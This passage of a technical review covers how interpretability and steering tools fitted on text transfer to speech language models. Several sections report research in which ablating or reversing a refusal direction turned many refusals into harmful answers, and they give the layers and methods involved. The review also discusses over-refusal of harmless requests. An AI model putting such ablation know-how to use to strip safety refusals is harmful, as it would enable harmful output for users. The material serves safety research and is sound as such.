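Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system whose backbone is Qwen2.5-0.5B. The backbone reads a written prompt and generates 25 speech tokens a second. The SAEs had 16,384 features, with 50 active per token on average, and were trained on about 250 million tokens. They show how much this backbone uses the same features for speech and text, but not whether a text-trained SAE transfers to speech, because their training data included speech.

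The researchers classified each feature by the 20 positions where it was most active. They called it an audio feature if at least 80% of those positions were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 20% were, and a mixed feature otherwise.

| Layer | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 (last) | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

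The share of mixed features peaked at 47.3% in layer 12 and was 40.9% in layer 14, before audio features became dominant. Explained variance was 0.97 to 0.99 in layers 0 to 8 and fell to 0.82 at layer 20, where text positions scored 0.08 higher than audio positions. At layer 4, audio positions scored slightly higher than text positions, so audio isn't always harder to reconstruct when an SAE is trained on both.

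The audio shares may be inflated. At three or four text tokens a second, a sequence containing only an English transcript and its speech tokens would be about 88% speech. A feature with no preference for speech or text would then exceed the 80% cut-off and count as an audio feature. CosyVoice3's written instructions reduce this imbalance, but the cut-off is hard to interpret without knowing the actual proportion of speech tokens.

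Mixed features also may not mean the same thing in text and speech. At layer 20, labels for text features had an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed ones. The same language model wrote and scored the labels, which could have raised all three figures. Some mixed features do look shared, such as one for the sound "ohl" in both writing and speech. But 0.558 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there is little evidence that most of them are.

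These results suggest trying a text-trained SAE on the early and middle layers rather than on layers 16 to 20, where many audio features would probably have no good match in the SAE. This may apply only to models that generate speech, because CosyVoice3 has to predict its next speech token in the late layers, while Ultravox has to predict a word.

*AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on activations from layers 5, 16 and 26 of Qwen2-Audio, which accepts audio input, using about 118,000 clips of speech and other sounds. An audio model captioned each feature's four most representative clips, and a text model summarised the captions to name the feature. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 random concepts rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names made the same way from the raw activations.

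This is good evidence that activations in a speech model can be split into parts that people can name. But the researchers chose the 5,000 most coherent features before naming them, so the ratings don't describe a typical feature. Their SAEs also used up to 250 features per position, five times as many as in CosyVoice3. Many of the training clips contained sounds such as animals or machines, so we can learn little from these features about whether a text feature for a topic like medicine would respond to a spoken question.

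The method Faisal and colleagues used to choose clips also needs changing for text-trained features. They multiplied a feature's average activation by the share of positions where it was active, which favours sounds that last. But in the interleaved models of Sternberg and colleagues, a decoded word was usually readable at only one or two positions in a given layer. A feature for that word would score low because it is active so briefly, even if it responds at the right positions.

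There is some evidence that speech and text share individual units. In the concept-neuron study by Lin and colleagues, matching sounds and descriptions shared significantly more neurons than mismatched ones in all nine combinations of model and task that allowed this test. One of the models was DeSTA2.5, whose frozen backbone was trained without any audio. However, these are MLP neurons rather than SAE features, and the labels didn't describe the words spoken.

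### Text-trained SAEs on images

Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma Scope worked poorly on image positions in the early layers. Reconstruction error, the number of active features and how well the feature labels fit all converged around layer 18 of 26. The backbone was frozen, so the early mismatch can't be due to changed weights. These results are the best available evidence that a text-trained SAE can work on non-text input without modification.

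But the result depends on the backbone. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and saw the same late convergence. On Llama 3.1 8B, image positions never converged. The SAE reconstructed their activations poorly at every layer and used too many features, and few feature labels matched the images. This problem could also affect Ultravox, which has a version built on the same model. Speech might do better because it contains words and because Ultravox is trained to match the text model's outputs, but nobody has tested this.

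In a work-in-progress post on LessWrong, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues describe how individual features transferred when they applied SAEs trained on Gemma 2B to a LLaVA model built from it. For 100 pictures of dolphins, the most common feature at layer 0 had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals was active in 88 of the 100. But at layer 12, a feature for cloud computing was active in 89 of 100 pictures of clouds.

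The cloud-computing feature may respond to the word "cloud" in general. If so, its label is too narrow because it was based on text about computing. Speech could make such mistakes more common, since words spelled differently can sound the same.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the SAE features, and it nearly matched the image encoder's accuracy at sorting pictures into 100 classes. This shows that the features preserve much of the information in the image. But a classifier can use a mislabelled feature as well as a correctly labelled one, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

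The layers where the SAE works best may be ones where the model no longer needs the audio positions. In LLaVA-NeXT, Rajaram and colleagues found that erasing all image positions after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. Fan and colleagues' patching results on Qwen3-Omni suggest something similar for audio positions in the last layers. An SAE applied there could accurately label information that the model has already used or ignored.

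Batra and colleagues continued training SAEs from Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope on three vision models. They trained one version on text positions, one on image positions and one on both. The text-only version had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. In the other two, the features' directions rotated more, especially in early layers. Text positions may be easier to reconstruct, but the smaller rotation suggests that the original features fit them better. This is a good reason to test text-trained SAEs on the text positions after the speech too.

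A text-trained SAE will probably do worst at audio positions in the first layers and best at text positions after the recording. This prediction is based on results from images, and it assumes that the SAE only has to recognise words and topics. Rajaram and colleagues found that image and text representations were mostly separate, with more overlap in deeper layers. Information about the speaker's voice could be separate from text representations in the same way.

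### Repairing a poor fit

Some repairs change only a few numbers, while others replace the dictionary or alter the speech model.

| Repair | What it changes | What it can fix | Text labels afterwards | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | One number per layer | Different activation lengths | Still apply | Standard for some text SAEs |
| Refitting biases | Biases and thresholds | Constant offsets | Probably still apply | No published test on speech |
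| Fine-tuning the SAE | The whole SAE | Moderate changes of direction | Need checking | Three vision models |
| Training the projector | The speech model | Mismatch at audio positions | Apply if training works | Vision models |
| Training anew | Everything in the SAE | Features that text never uses | Lost | CosyVoice3 and Qwen2-Audio |

*Rescaling* multiplies a copy of each speech activation by a fixed number, so that the typical length of speech activations matches that of text activations, then divides the reconstruction by the same number. In the worked example, multiplying by 1/0.6 brings the result back to 3.0. Rescaling requires one pass over unlabelled recordings.

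*Refitting biases* can also be simple. If $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the mean speech and text activations, shifting every speech activation by $\mu_T-\mu_S$ is equivalent to changing the encoder's bias:

$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-\mu_S+\mu_T)+b = W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + \big[b+W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mu_T-\mu_S)\big]$$

In the example, changing the bias from −1.0 to −4.0 makes the feature give 3.0 with the word and −0.5 without it, as it did on text. The reconstruction needs the opposite shift. The recordings and texts used for the means must have the same content, or the correction also removes information about content. For example, if every recording was about medicine and the texts covered many topics, the shift would suppress medical features.

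A researcher could also train the biases and thresholds on speech while keeping all directions fixed. The SAE files that Batra and colleagues released (*MMDiff*) store them separately from the weights. For an SAE with 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B, this would train about 70,000 parameters and leave 268 million unchanged. Training so few parameters is unlikely to give a feature a new meaning.

*Fine-tuning the SAE* starts from the text dictionary, so each feature can keep its number and be compared with its earlier version. Batra and colleagues did this with activations from 50,000 image questions. The cosine between a feature's old and new directions shows how far it has moved, and the features that moved most need new labels. Starting from the text dictionary may have other advantages. When the researchers trained an SAE from random weights on the same data, its ten highest-ranked features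 for spatial questions were active on every test item, and removing them barely changed the model's accuracy.

*Training the projector towards the dictionary* leaves the SAE alone and changes the speech model instead. Kravets and colleagues kept the image encoder and language model frozen and added the SAE's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\|^2$$

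Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the answer, $e^l$ holds the activations at the image positions in layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers with the constraint. With the constraint, the text SAE fitted the activations at image positions from the first layer, even in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of images with a matching label roughly tripled. Gemma 2 2B's overall ability got slightly worse, while the Llama model improved on most tests.

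The lower reconstruction error is weak evidence of success, because the projector was trained to reduce it. The better label match is more convincing, as is the finding that directions from the text SAE could now edit the model's representation of its visual input. For speech, a second SAE not used in training would be a useful check. This repair changes the model, so it can't help someone who needs to inspect an existing speech model as it is.

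*Training anew* is the only option in the table that discards the original dictionary completely. It makes sense when the aim is to find features for voices or sounds, as in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), but the new features need labels. Kravets and colleagues estimate that relabelling the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries would take about half a million requests to a language model. The features also depend partly on the random seed. In the Whisper and HuBERT study, just over half reappeared when Aparin and colleagues repeated the training with a different seed.

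Some of the old labels may still be usable. If the old and new SAEs are run on the same written prompts, the overlap score can identify pairs of old and new features that are active on the same prompts. A new feature with a close match could provisionally take the old feature's label until someone checks it on recordings.

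## Steering a speech model with vectors found from text

Researchers have directly tested text-derived steering vectors on speech, but not yet text-trained sparse autoencoders. In the most detailed test, Foo and Lee looked for the layers where a speech model's refusals depend on the refusal direction, then checked whether a direction fitted on written prompts has the same effect on recordings.

### Where refusal depends on the direction

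Foo and Lee used 588 matched pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests in 14 categories. They measured refusal by comparing words that open a refusal with words that open a helpful answer. If $z_t$ is the score the model gives token $t$ as the first token of its answer, the *refusal margin* is

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains openers such as "I'm" and "Sorry" and $\mathcal{C}$ contains openers such as "Sure" and "Here". In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful recordings had an average margin of 6.85, which makes the refusal openers about 940 times as probable as the helpful ones.

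The researchers removed the direction at one site at a time and recorded how the margin changed. These figures are for 238 harmful recordings from the four held-out categories:

| Where they removed it | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

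Ablating the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin to −0.25, making the two kinds of opener almost equally probable. Restoring each prompt's original value along the direction recovered 95% of the lost margin, while restoring a value along a random direction recovered none. Adding the direction to harmless recordings raised their margin by 7.24.

Replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 clips, so the audio path matters even though the effect at the projector was small. The projector directions came from averages over whole clips, so they could miss information that depends on where in the clip it occurs. The result is still encouraging for text-derived vectors, because the strongest effects are inside the backbone, where such vectors can act.

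The other four models followed the same pattern. The effects were largest at layer 18 in Voxtral and at layer 20 in Ultravox, DeSTA2.5 and Audio Flamingo 3, which descends from the same text model as Qwen2.5-Omni.

### From written prompts to recordings

Foo and Lee fitted a second direction in Qwen2.5-Omni by giving its backbone the same prompts as text. Removing this text-fitted direction while the model processed recordings had 0.99 times the effect of removing the speech-fitted one. On written prompts, removing the speech-fitted direction had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text-fitted one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76.

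A simplified calculation shows how a cosine of 0.76 is compatible with a transfer of 0.99. Suppose refusal depends only on the text-fitted direction, and the speech-fitted direction combines it with a difference between the clips that doesn't affect refusal. If the harmful recordings differ from the harmless ones by 1 along the speech-fitted direction, only 0.76 of that difference matters for refusal. Removing either direction eliminates that 0.76, so the ratio is 1. On text, removing the speech-fitted direction would eliminate only $0.76^2$, or 0.58, of the relevant difference. The measured 0.99 and 0.73 show the same asymmetry, but this is only one possible explanation, and Foo and Lee did not test it.

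Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, found an even closer match in the same model. Their text and speech refusal vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.974 and almost equal lengths. They didn't pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, so the two vectors may share a large topic component, which would raise the cosine similarity.

Transfer may be weaker when a request is partly spoken and partly written. Wang and colleagues split requests between formats, for example by writing a question about "the thing in the image" and putting the key word in the image. When requests combined text with images, audio or video, the refusal vectors were only 45% to 72% as long as the vector for text-only requests. The refusal rate fell from about 97% for requests in a single format to below 80% for split requests.

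In the study by Foo and Lee, paraphrased recordings kept 0.75 of the effect, but the model may still transcribe the speech internally and apply its text-based refusal to the transcript. If so, that would be a good reason to expect text tools to transfer to speech.

Both directions came from the speech model after its audio training, so the 0.99 shows transfer to a new kind of input but not to weights changed by that training.

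### Readable at layer 8 but barely used there

In Qwen2.5-Omni, projecting activations onto a layer's direction separated harmful from harmless recordings with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every backbone layer Foo and Lee tested. But removing the direction at layer 8 had about one seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16.

AUROC doesn't depend on how much higher the harmful prompts score. In a hypothetical example, harmful prompts have a value of 0.2 along the refusal direction at layer 8 and harmless ones have 0, with almost no variation within either group, so a probe separates them perfectly. Layers 9 to 16 then use the words of the request to add 9.8 to the harmful prompts. Removing the direction at layer 8 deletes only 0.2 of the eventual 10, while removing it at layer 16 deletes all 10.

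The later layers can do this because the request is still present at the audio positions. Ablation at layer 8 removes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the readout position, where the researchers fitted the direction. At the audio positions, information about harm may lie along other directions, so attention in later layers can collect it again.

A probe at layer 8 might also be detecting the harmless prompts' template, which the model doesn't need in order to decide whether to refuse.

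Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, which was 85% of the effect of removing the direction at layer 16 alone in the same run. This could be a sign of *self-repair*, where later layers restore what an earlier ablation removed. But the range includes layers 14 and 15, which have large effects of their own. Removing only the directions at layers 8 to 12 would be a cleaner test.

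Readability is therefore a poor guide to where a vector will change behaviour. Switching components off is more informative, especially when unrelated tasks serve as controls. In their concept-neuron study, Lin and colleagues switched off neurons that respond to the same emotion in both speech and text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, switching off about 1,600 neurons was enough to lower accuracy on emotion questions by more than 10%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks didn't fall that far until they had switched off about 72,000. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and task showed this selective damage.

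### From the first word to the whole answer

The margin covers only the first word, and changing it doesn't always change the answer. Foo and Lee also let the models write full answers and used a classifier to count how many refusals became harmful answers after ablation.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before ablation | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
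|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, so they may still have favoured refusal after the ablation. Subtracting the margin changes from the starting margins leaves about 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA2.5. This estimate is rough because the behavioural results and the margin changes come from separate runs. It also doesn't explain Voxtral, where the same subtraction gives a negative margin but only half the refusals changed. DeSTA2.5's written transcript might also help it to refuse after the ablation.

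Foo and Lee's method may also understate the direction's effect, because they removed the direction at only one layer, while Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer. A fair comparison between models would try both methods and count harmful answers each time.

The original effect of −7.10 lowers the odds of a refusal opener by a factor of about 1,200. The refit with naturally worded harmless prompts gives a smaller effect of −1.79, which still lowers the odds by a factor of about six. But the direction isn't specific to harm. With two other synthetic voices, ablation lowered the margin by almost 3 on safe prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to detect unnecessary refusals.

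All the speech was synthetic, so the 0.99 is strong evidence only for clear, scripted requests in one model, not for real calls to a voice assistant, which have hesitations and background noise.

### SARSteer and the sign of the vector

The results that Lin and colleagues report for SARSteer, their method for making speech models refuse harmful requests, seem to contradict this. They conclude that steering vectors derived from speech fail and that vectors derived from text work. Their tests used spoken requests with a written instruction to give detailed steps. They fitted the vectors on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and tested them on 250 other harmful ones. A language model judged whether each answer helped with the harmful request, which gives the attack success rate:

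| Model | No steering | Harmful-to-safe vector, from speech | Compliance-to-refusal vector, from speech | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

The harmful-to-safe vector made every model less safe, but its sign offers a simple explanation. The analysis here is an inference from the paper's equations, not a conclusion that Lin and colleagues draw. The vector is the reverse of a refusal direction $r$, so adding it to the activations subtracts $r$:

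$$v_{\mathrm{h2s}} = \mu_{\mathrm{safe}} - \mu_{\mathrm{harm}} = -r, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_{\mathrm{h2s}} = h - \alpha r$$

Adding $v_{\mathrm{h2s}}$ moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of requests that the model answers. The model complied more often with the vector added, as expected if the direction works.

The paper's other figures support this explanation. For the three newer models, it reports the refusal rate on harmless requests and a balanced score that combines this rate with the one for harmful requests, so the refusal rate on harmful requests can be calculated. With the harmful-to-safe vector, that calculated rate fell from 43.6% to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni, from 91.6% to 31.2% in Qwen3-Omni and from 43.2% to 30.8% in Voxtral. General damage to the model probably isn't the cause, at least in Qwen2-Audio, whose score on a broad audio test fell only from 7.43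 to 7.32 out of 10.

Two results fit the explanation less well. On AJailBench, a set of audio attacks, the same vector lowered the attack success rate in Qwen2-Audio from 48.8% to 38.5%. It also lowered the rate on all four test sets in the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which hasn't had instruction training. But the base version's balanced score stayed close to 50%, so it wasn't selectively refusing harmful requests. A model without that training may not have a clear refusal direction to reverse. Repeating the experiment with $-v_{\mathrm{h2s}}$ would be a simple test of the explanation.

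The sign doesn't explain the compliance-to-refusal result. For that vector, Lin and colleagues subtracted the mean for harmful requests the model answered from the mean for those it refused. Adding it should increase refusals, but the attack success rate rose in four of the five models. One possible reason is that the two groups contain different requests, so the vector may partly encode topic. Some groups may also have been very small. If Qwen3-Omni refused about 92% of the fitting prompts, as it did in the test, the compliance mean came from only about eight of the 100. Neither explanation has been tested, so the result is still evidence that a speech-derived vector can fail.

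Lin and colleagues instead attribute both failures to harmful and safe recordings lying too far apart for steering to work. They cite a linear CKA of 0.06 between harmful and safe recordings, compared with 0.67 for text. But CKA subtracts each group's mean before comparing them, and the harmful-to-safe vector is the difference between those means. A low CKA therefore doesn't indicate whether that vector works. Clear separation between the groups can even make the difference between their means easier to estimate.

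The SARSteer vector isn't purely text-derived either. Lin and colleagues ran each harmful recording $a$ with its written instruction $t$, then again with a refusal sentence $p$ added, such as "I cannot assist with that":

$$\hat{v} = \mu(a,\, t+p) - \mu(a,\, t)$$

The recording is present both times, so subtracting the means removes some of its effect. It may not remove all of it, because the model may respond differently to the refusal sentence after a harmful recording than after a harmless one. The attack success rate in Qwen2-Audio was 27.6% when the researchers used harmless recordings, compared with 10.8% when they used harmful ones. The choice of recordings matters, so SARSteer doesn't test whether a vector fitted on written prompts alone transfers to speech.

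Before applying the vector, the method also removes the ten directions in which activations for safe requests vary most, to limit unnecessary refusals. The full method works well in Qwen2-Audio and helps in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 43.6% to 61.2%. In Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, the refusal rate fell by 2 and 4 points, respectively, but the attack success rate also fell, so some of the improvement there may come from less useful answers rather than clear refusals.

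### Text-derived vectors for other behaviour

Text-derived vectors can change behaviour other than refusal. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a reasoning vector from 100 written mathematics problems by taking the activations with a cue to reason step by step and subtracting those without it. Adding the vector while the models answered spoken questions raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points over the cue alone. A vector made from the same problems read aloud added 1.4 points.

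| Model | Gain from written problems | Gain from spoken problems |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

On average, the text-derived vector did better than the speech-derived one. Ieong and colleagues suggest that text gives a more reliable estimate because the models reason better on written problems. In Voxtral, the text-derived vector achieved almost its full gain with ten problems, while the speech-derived vector kept improving up to about 40. However, the gains are small and the baselines didn't include random vectors.

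*Steering Speech-Language Models* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) used vectors found from text to steer which script a model writes its transcripts in. The vectors came from having the models translate 30 written English sentences. Phi-4-Multimodal often wrote Russian speech in Latin letters, and adding the Russian vector lowered its character error rate from 91.4% to 62.2%. In Qwen2-Audio, the Arabic vector lowered the rate from 45.9% to 40.5%, but the Russian one made almost no difference.

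Some text-derived changes affect what a model reports about a voice. In the concept-neuron study, Lin and colleagues compared written descriptions such as "The speaker feels happy" with descriptions of other emotions, and shifted the shared neurons by the difference. At suitable strengths, Qwen2.5-Omni then described every silent clip as happy, compared with 20% before. Shifting the best random set of neurons raised this to 45%, which shows how easily an answer about silence can change. Across emotion, gender, language and animal sounds, the shift beat random neurons for 35 of 48 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, but for only 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5. A frozen backbone like DeSTA2.5's therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work well.

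### Vectors from the original text model

The researchers in all these speech experiments fitted the vectors inside the speech model itself. The closest evidence on vectors from the original text model comes from work on images. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and added them to image models built on those text models. Image training had changed the models' weights, so the vectors had to work with both different weights and a new kind of input.

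The researchers used short sentences to build vectors for concepts such as counting and spatial relations. One method took the average activation for words related to the concept and subtracted the average for other words. A second averaged suitable features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and a third used the direction of a linear probe. The researchers used several hundred image questions to choose the layer and steering strength, then tested the vectors on 150 others.

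Steering with the difference of means raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial questions from 76.0% to 83.3%, or by 11 questions out of 150. The best gain for counting was 3.3 points, or five questions. On five further datasets, with the layer and strength fixed in advance, the average gains were 7.6 points for the difference of means, 6.0 for SAE features and 3.9 for probes. Adding a written instruction raised accuracy by only 1.0 point.

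Much of this average comes from one model, Idefics3, whose score on CLEVR, a counting test, rose from 59.8% to 94.0% with steering. Without steering, it scored 66.5% on a harder version of the test, so something other than counting ability, perhaps the way it phrased its answers, may have lowered the 59.8% score. The main results also compare steering with prompting rather than with random vectors.

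A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence that a vector can keep its meaning when moved from text to images. Gan and colleagues took the "red" feature from a text-trained SAE and added it at the image positions while PaliGemma2-10B processed an image of a yellow-orange square. As they increased the strength, the most probable colour word changed to orange and then to red. This suggests that a text SAE feature could also steer a speech model. Running the same test by adding a vector from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Omni would fill the largest gap in the evidence on speech.

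### Choosing the sign, layer and scale

A steering vector is best tested first on written prompts in the speech model, because a failure there can't be due to spoken input. For refusal, the vector is the model's activations on harmful requests minus its activations on harmless ones. Adding it during harmless requests should produce more refusals, and subtracting it during harmful ones should produce fewer. It's best to repeat both tests on recordings before deciding that a vector has failed. The text-model study *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses one sign to cause refusals and the other to prevent them.

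The best layer depends on the model and the behaviour. In that study, the best refusal vectors came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen3 8B, and the template token they came from also differed. For transcription in Qwen2-Audio, Baroudi and colleagues had the most success between layers 10 and 16, while Ieong and colleagues steered only the last few layers. A sensible search starts at the layer that works best on text and covers several layers on either side, using recordings set aside for the search.

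The layer with the largest rise in refusals may be a bad choice, because the vector may make the model refuse everything. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a better criterion in image models. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$S_\ell = \Delta_{\mathrm{risky}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\mathrm{benign}}(\ell)$$

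where each $\Delta$ is the rise in the refusal score when they add the vector. They choose the layer with the largest difference. In Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals rose most generally in layers 19 to 30, but the vector was particularly selective at layer 16. The same calculation would work with harmful and harmless recordings.

The choice of which positions to steer also needs testing. Steering the audio positions helped in Qwen2-Audio, although it could damage the information about what the speaker said. When Baroudi and colleagues added a transcription vector without a written instruction, the word error rate was 8.35% with all positions steered and 14.90% with only the text positions steered. For image models, the best choice varied between models and tasks.

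A scale that works in one model can be useless in another. For vectors of length one, Gan and colleagues searched strengths from 10 to 60 in PaliGemma2 but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, because its activations were much shorter. A more comparable measure is the length of the added vector relative to the activation:

$$s = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{\|h\|}$$

An added vector of length 2 would be 5% as long as a text activation of length 40 but only 0.5% as long as a speech activation of length 400. Measuring $s$ separately at audio and text positions shows whether this is a problem. For a difference-of-means vector, $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the full average difference between the two groups, so it is a natural starting point when steering a single layer. Steering several layers usually requires a smaller $\alpha$ at each. Lin and colleagues used 0.1 per layer, and Ieong and colleagues used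 0.025 to 0.1.

Baroudi and colleagues also needed smaller values at deeper layers. Another precaution is to restore the activation's original length after adding the vector, as Ieong and colleagues did:

$$\hat{h} = (h+\alpha v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h+\alpha v\|}$$

This prevents activations from growing, but a large $\alpha$ can still turn them too far from their original direction.

Once the settings are fixed, the final test should use new recordings and full answers. It should compare the text-derived vector with a random vector of the same length, a speech-fitted vector with its own tuned scale, and a written instruction, which may do the same job more simply. With an instruction to transcribe, Baroudi and colleagues measured a word error rate of 4.18% without steering, 3.75% with the task vector and 4.31% with a random vector, so the improvement was specific to the task vector.

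When evaluating refusal, the model's answers to harmless requests matter as much as its answers to harmful ones. One defensive prompt that Lin and colleagues tested lowered the attack success rate in Qwen2.5-Omni to 25.2%, a lower rate than with SARSteer, but it also made the model refuse 54.4% of harmless requests. People should also read a sample of the answers. In a check of 500 answers, the automatic judge labelled as unsafe 43 that people considered safe, typically because the model refused and then explained the danger. It labelled as safe only three that people considered unsafe.

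Other failures appear only when someone reads or listens to the whole output. Without a written instruction, the transcription vector often produced a correct transcript and then added invented text. In the full-duplex model studied in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), steering towards anger or surprise made the voice sound happier and its words harder to understand. Checks on models that speak should therefore include a transcript of the generated audio and a sample for people to listen to.

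## Finding what text-trained tools miss in speech

Most tests so far have used clear synthetic readings of written prompts. These recordings vary little in tone, speaker or background sound, so a tool can pass even if it misses all three. Its training text has no examples of them either, since text can only describe how something sounds. A refusal direction that works on read-aloud prompts may therefore stop matching the model's behaviour when a user shouts or whispers the same words.

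A text-fitted tool can fail to respond to delivery for three reasons. The encoder or projector may have dropped the information before it reached the backbone. The information may be present in the backbone but affect neither the model's output nor the tool's. Or the model may use it along directions that text never activated. The tool misrepresents what the model will do only in this last case.

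### Speaking style that models hear but don't use

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, laughing and whispered. They trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the style and tested it on a speaker excluded from training. They also asked each model to describe the speaker's tone.

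In Qwen2-Audio, the probe identified the speaking style correctly about 79% of the time at both the first and last backbone layers, compared with 14% for guessing. The model's descriptions were right only 20% of the time, and 1% of the time for whispers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe's accuracy fell from 81% to 74% through the backbone, but the model described 54% of all clips and 94% of the whispers correctly. Both backbones contain information about the speaking style, but only Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions depend on it much.

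The researchers also used normalised mutual information to measure how closely the descriptions followed the words and the style. It is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for a perfect match. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.234 for words and 0.006 for style, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.140 and 0.374. There were far more sentences than styles, which inflates the scores for words, but the difference between the models remained when the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters. They attribute this difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to generate speech. That explanation is plausible but not established, because the two models also have different text backbones and training data.

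A third model, Chroma, is their example of information that never reaches the language model. Their evidence is that CKA between speaking styles is close to 1 in the language model's layers, but they didn't train probes on those layers. They also found CKA of 0.92 to 1.00 in Whisper, where a probe still identified the style 83% of the time. In the later parts of Chroma, probe accuracy rose from 57% to 80%. Information that had disappeared couldn't come back unless it arrived by another route, so Chroma doesn't clearly show that the information is absent.

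Even when tone reaches a text backbone, the backbone may need training to use it. Cui and colleagues fed vectors describing prosody (the rhythm, pitch and stress of speech) into Qwen2.5-7B, and it did much worse on tasks about tone without training on them than with it. If a speech model learns to use tone only during audio training, a tool fitted on the original text model cannot have learned how the speech model does this.

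### Pitch, loudness and noise

Billa trained probes for pitch and for energy, which is roughly loudness. In Ultravox, the energy probe explained 86% of the variance at the first layer of the backbone and 83% at the last, while the pitch probe explained 37% and 31%. In Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 92% and 86% for energy, and 63% and 48% for pitch. Much of this information is therefore still present at the last layer.

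To find out whether the models use it, Billa erased the two directions that best predicted pitch and energy. Accuracy changed as follows:

| What Billa erased | Ultravox, emotion | Ultravox, sarcasm | Ultravox, news topic | Qwen2-Audio, emotion | Qwen2-Audio, sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.8% | 57.2% | 82.9% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| Pitch and energy | 37.7% | 53.2% | 70.0% | 25.5% | 50.0% |
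| 159 random directions | 18.9% | 51.2% | 78.9% | 19.1% | 50.0% |

The small losses on emotion and sarcasm suggest that Ultravox has the acoustic information but hardly uses it. But both models' accuracy on sarcasm was already near chance, so it had little room to fall. Ultravox also lost 13 points on news topics, where tone shouldn't matter, so the erasure must have disrupted something else. Billa suggests that the probes may have detected artefacts of the synthetic voices in the news recordings.

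Qwen2-Audio's 18-point loss on emotion doesn't establish that it uses pitch and energy, because the erasure also made the words harder to decode in that model, which may have lowered its accuracy. Emotion scores fell even further when Billa erased random directions, although that removed many more dimensions. The evidence favours the view that pitch and energy information is present but mostly unused in Ultravox, but it doesn't settle whether Qwen2-Audio uses it.

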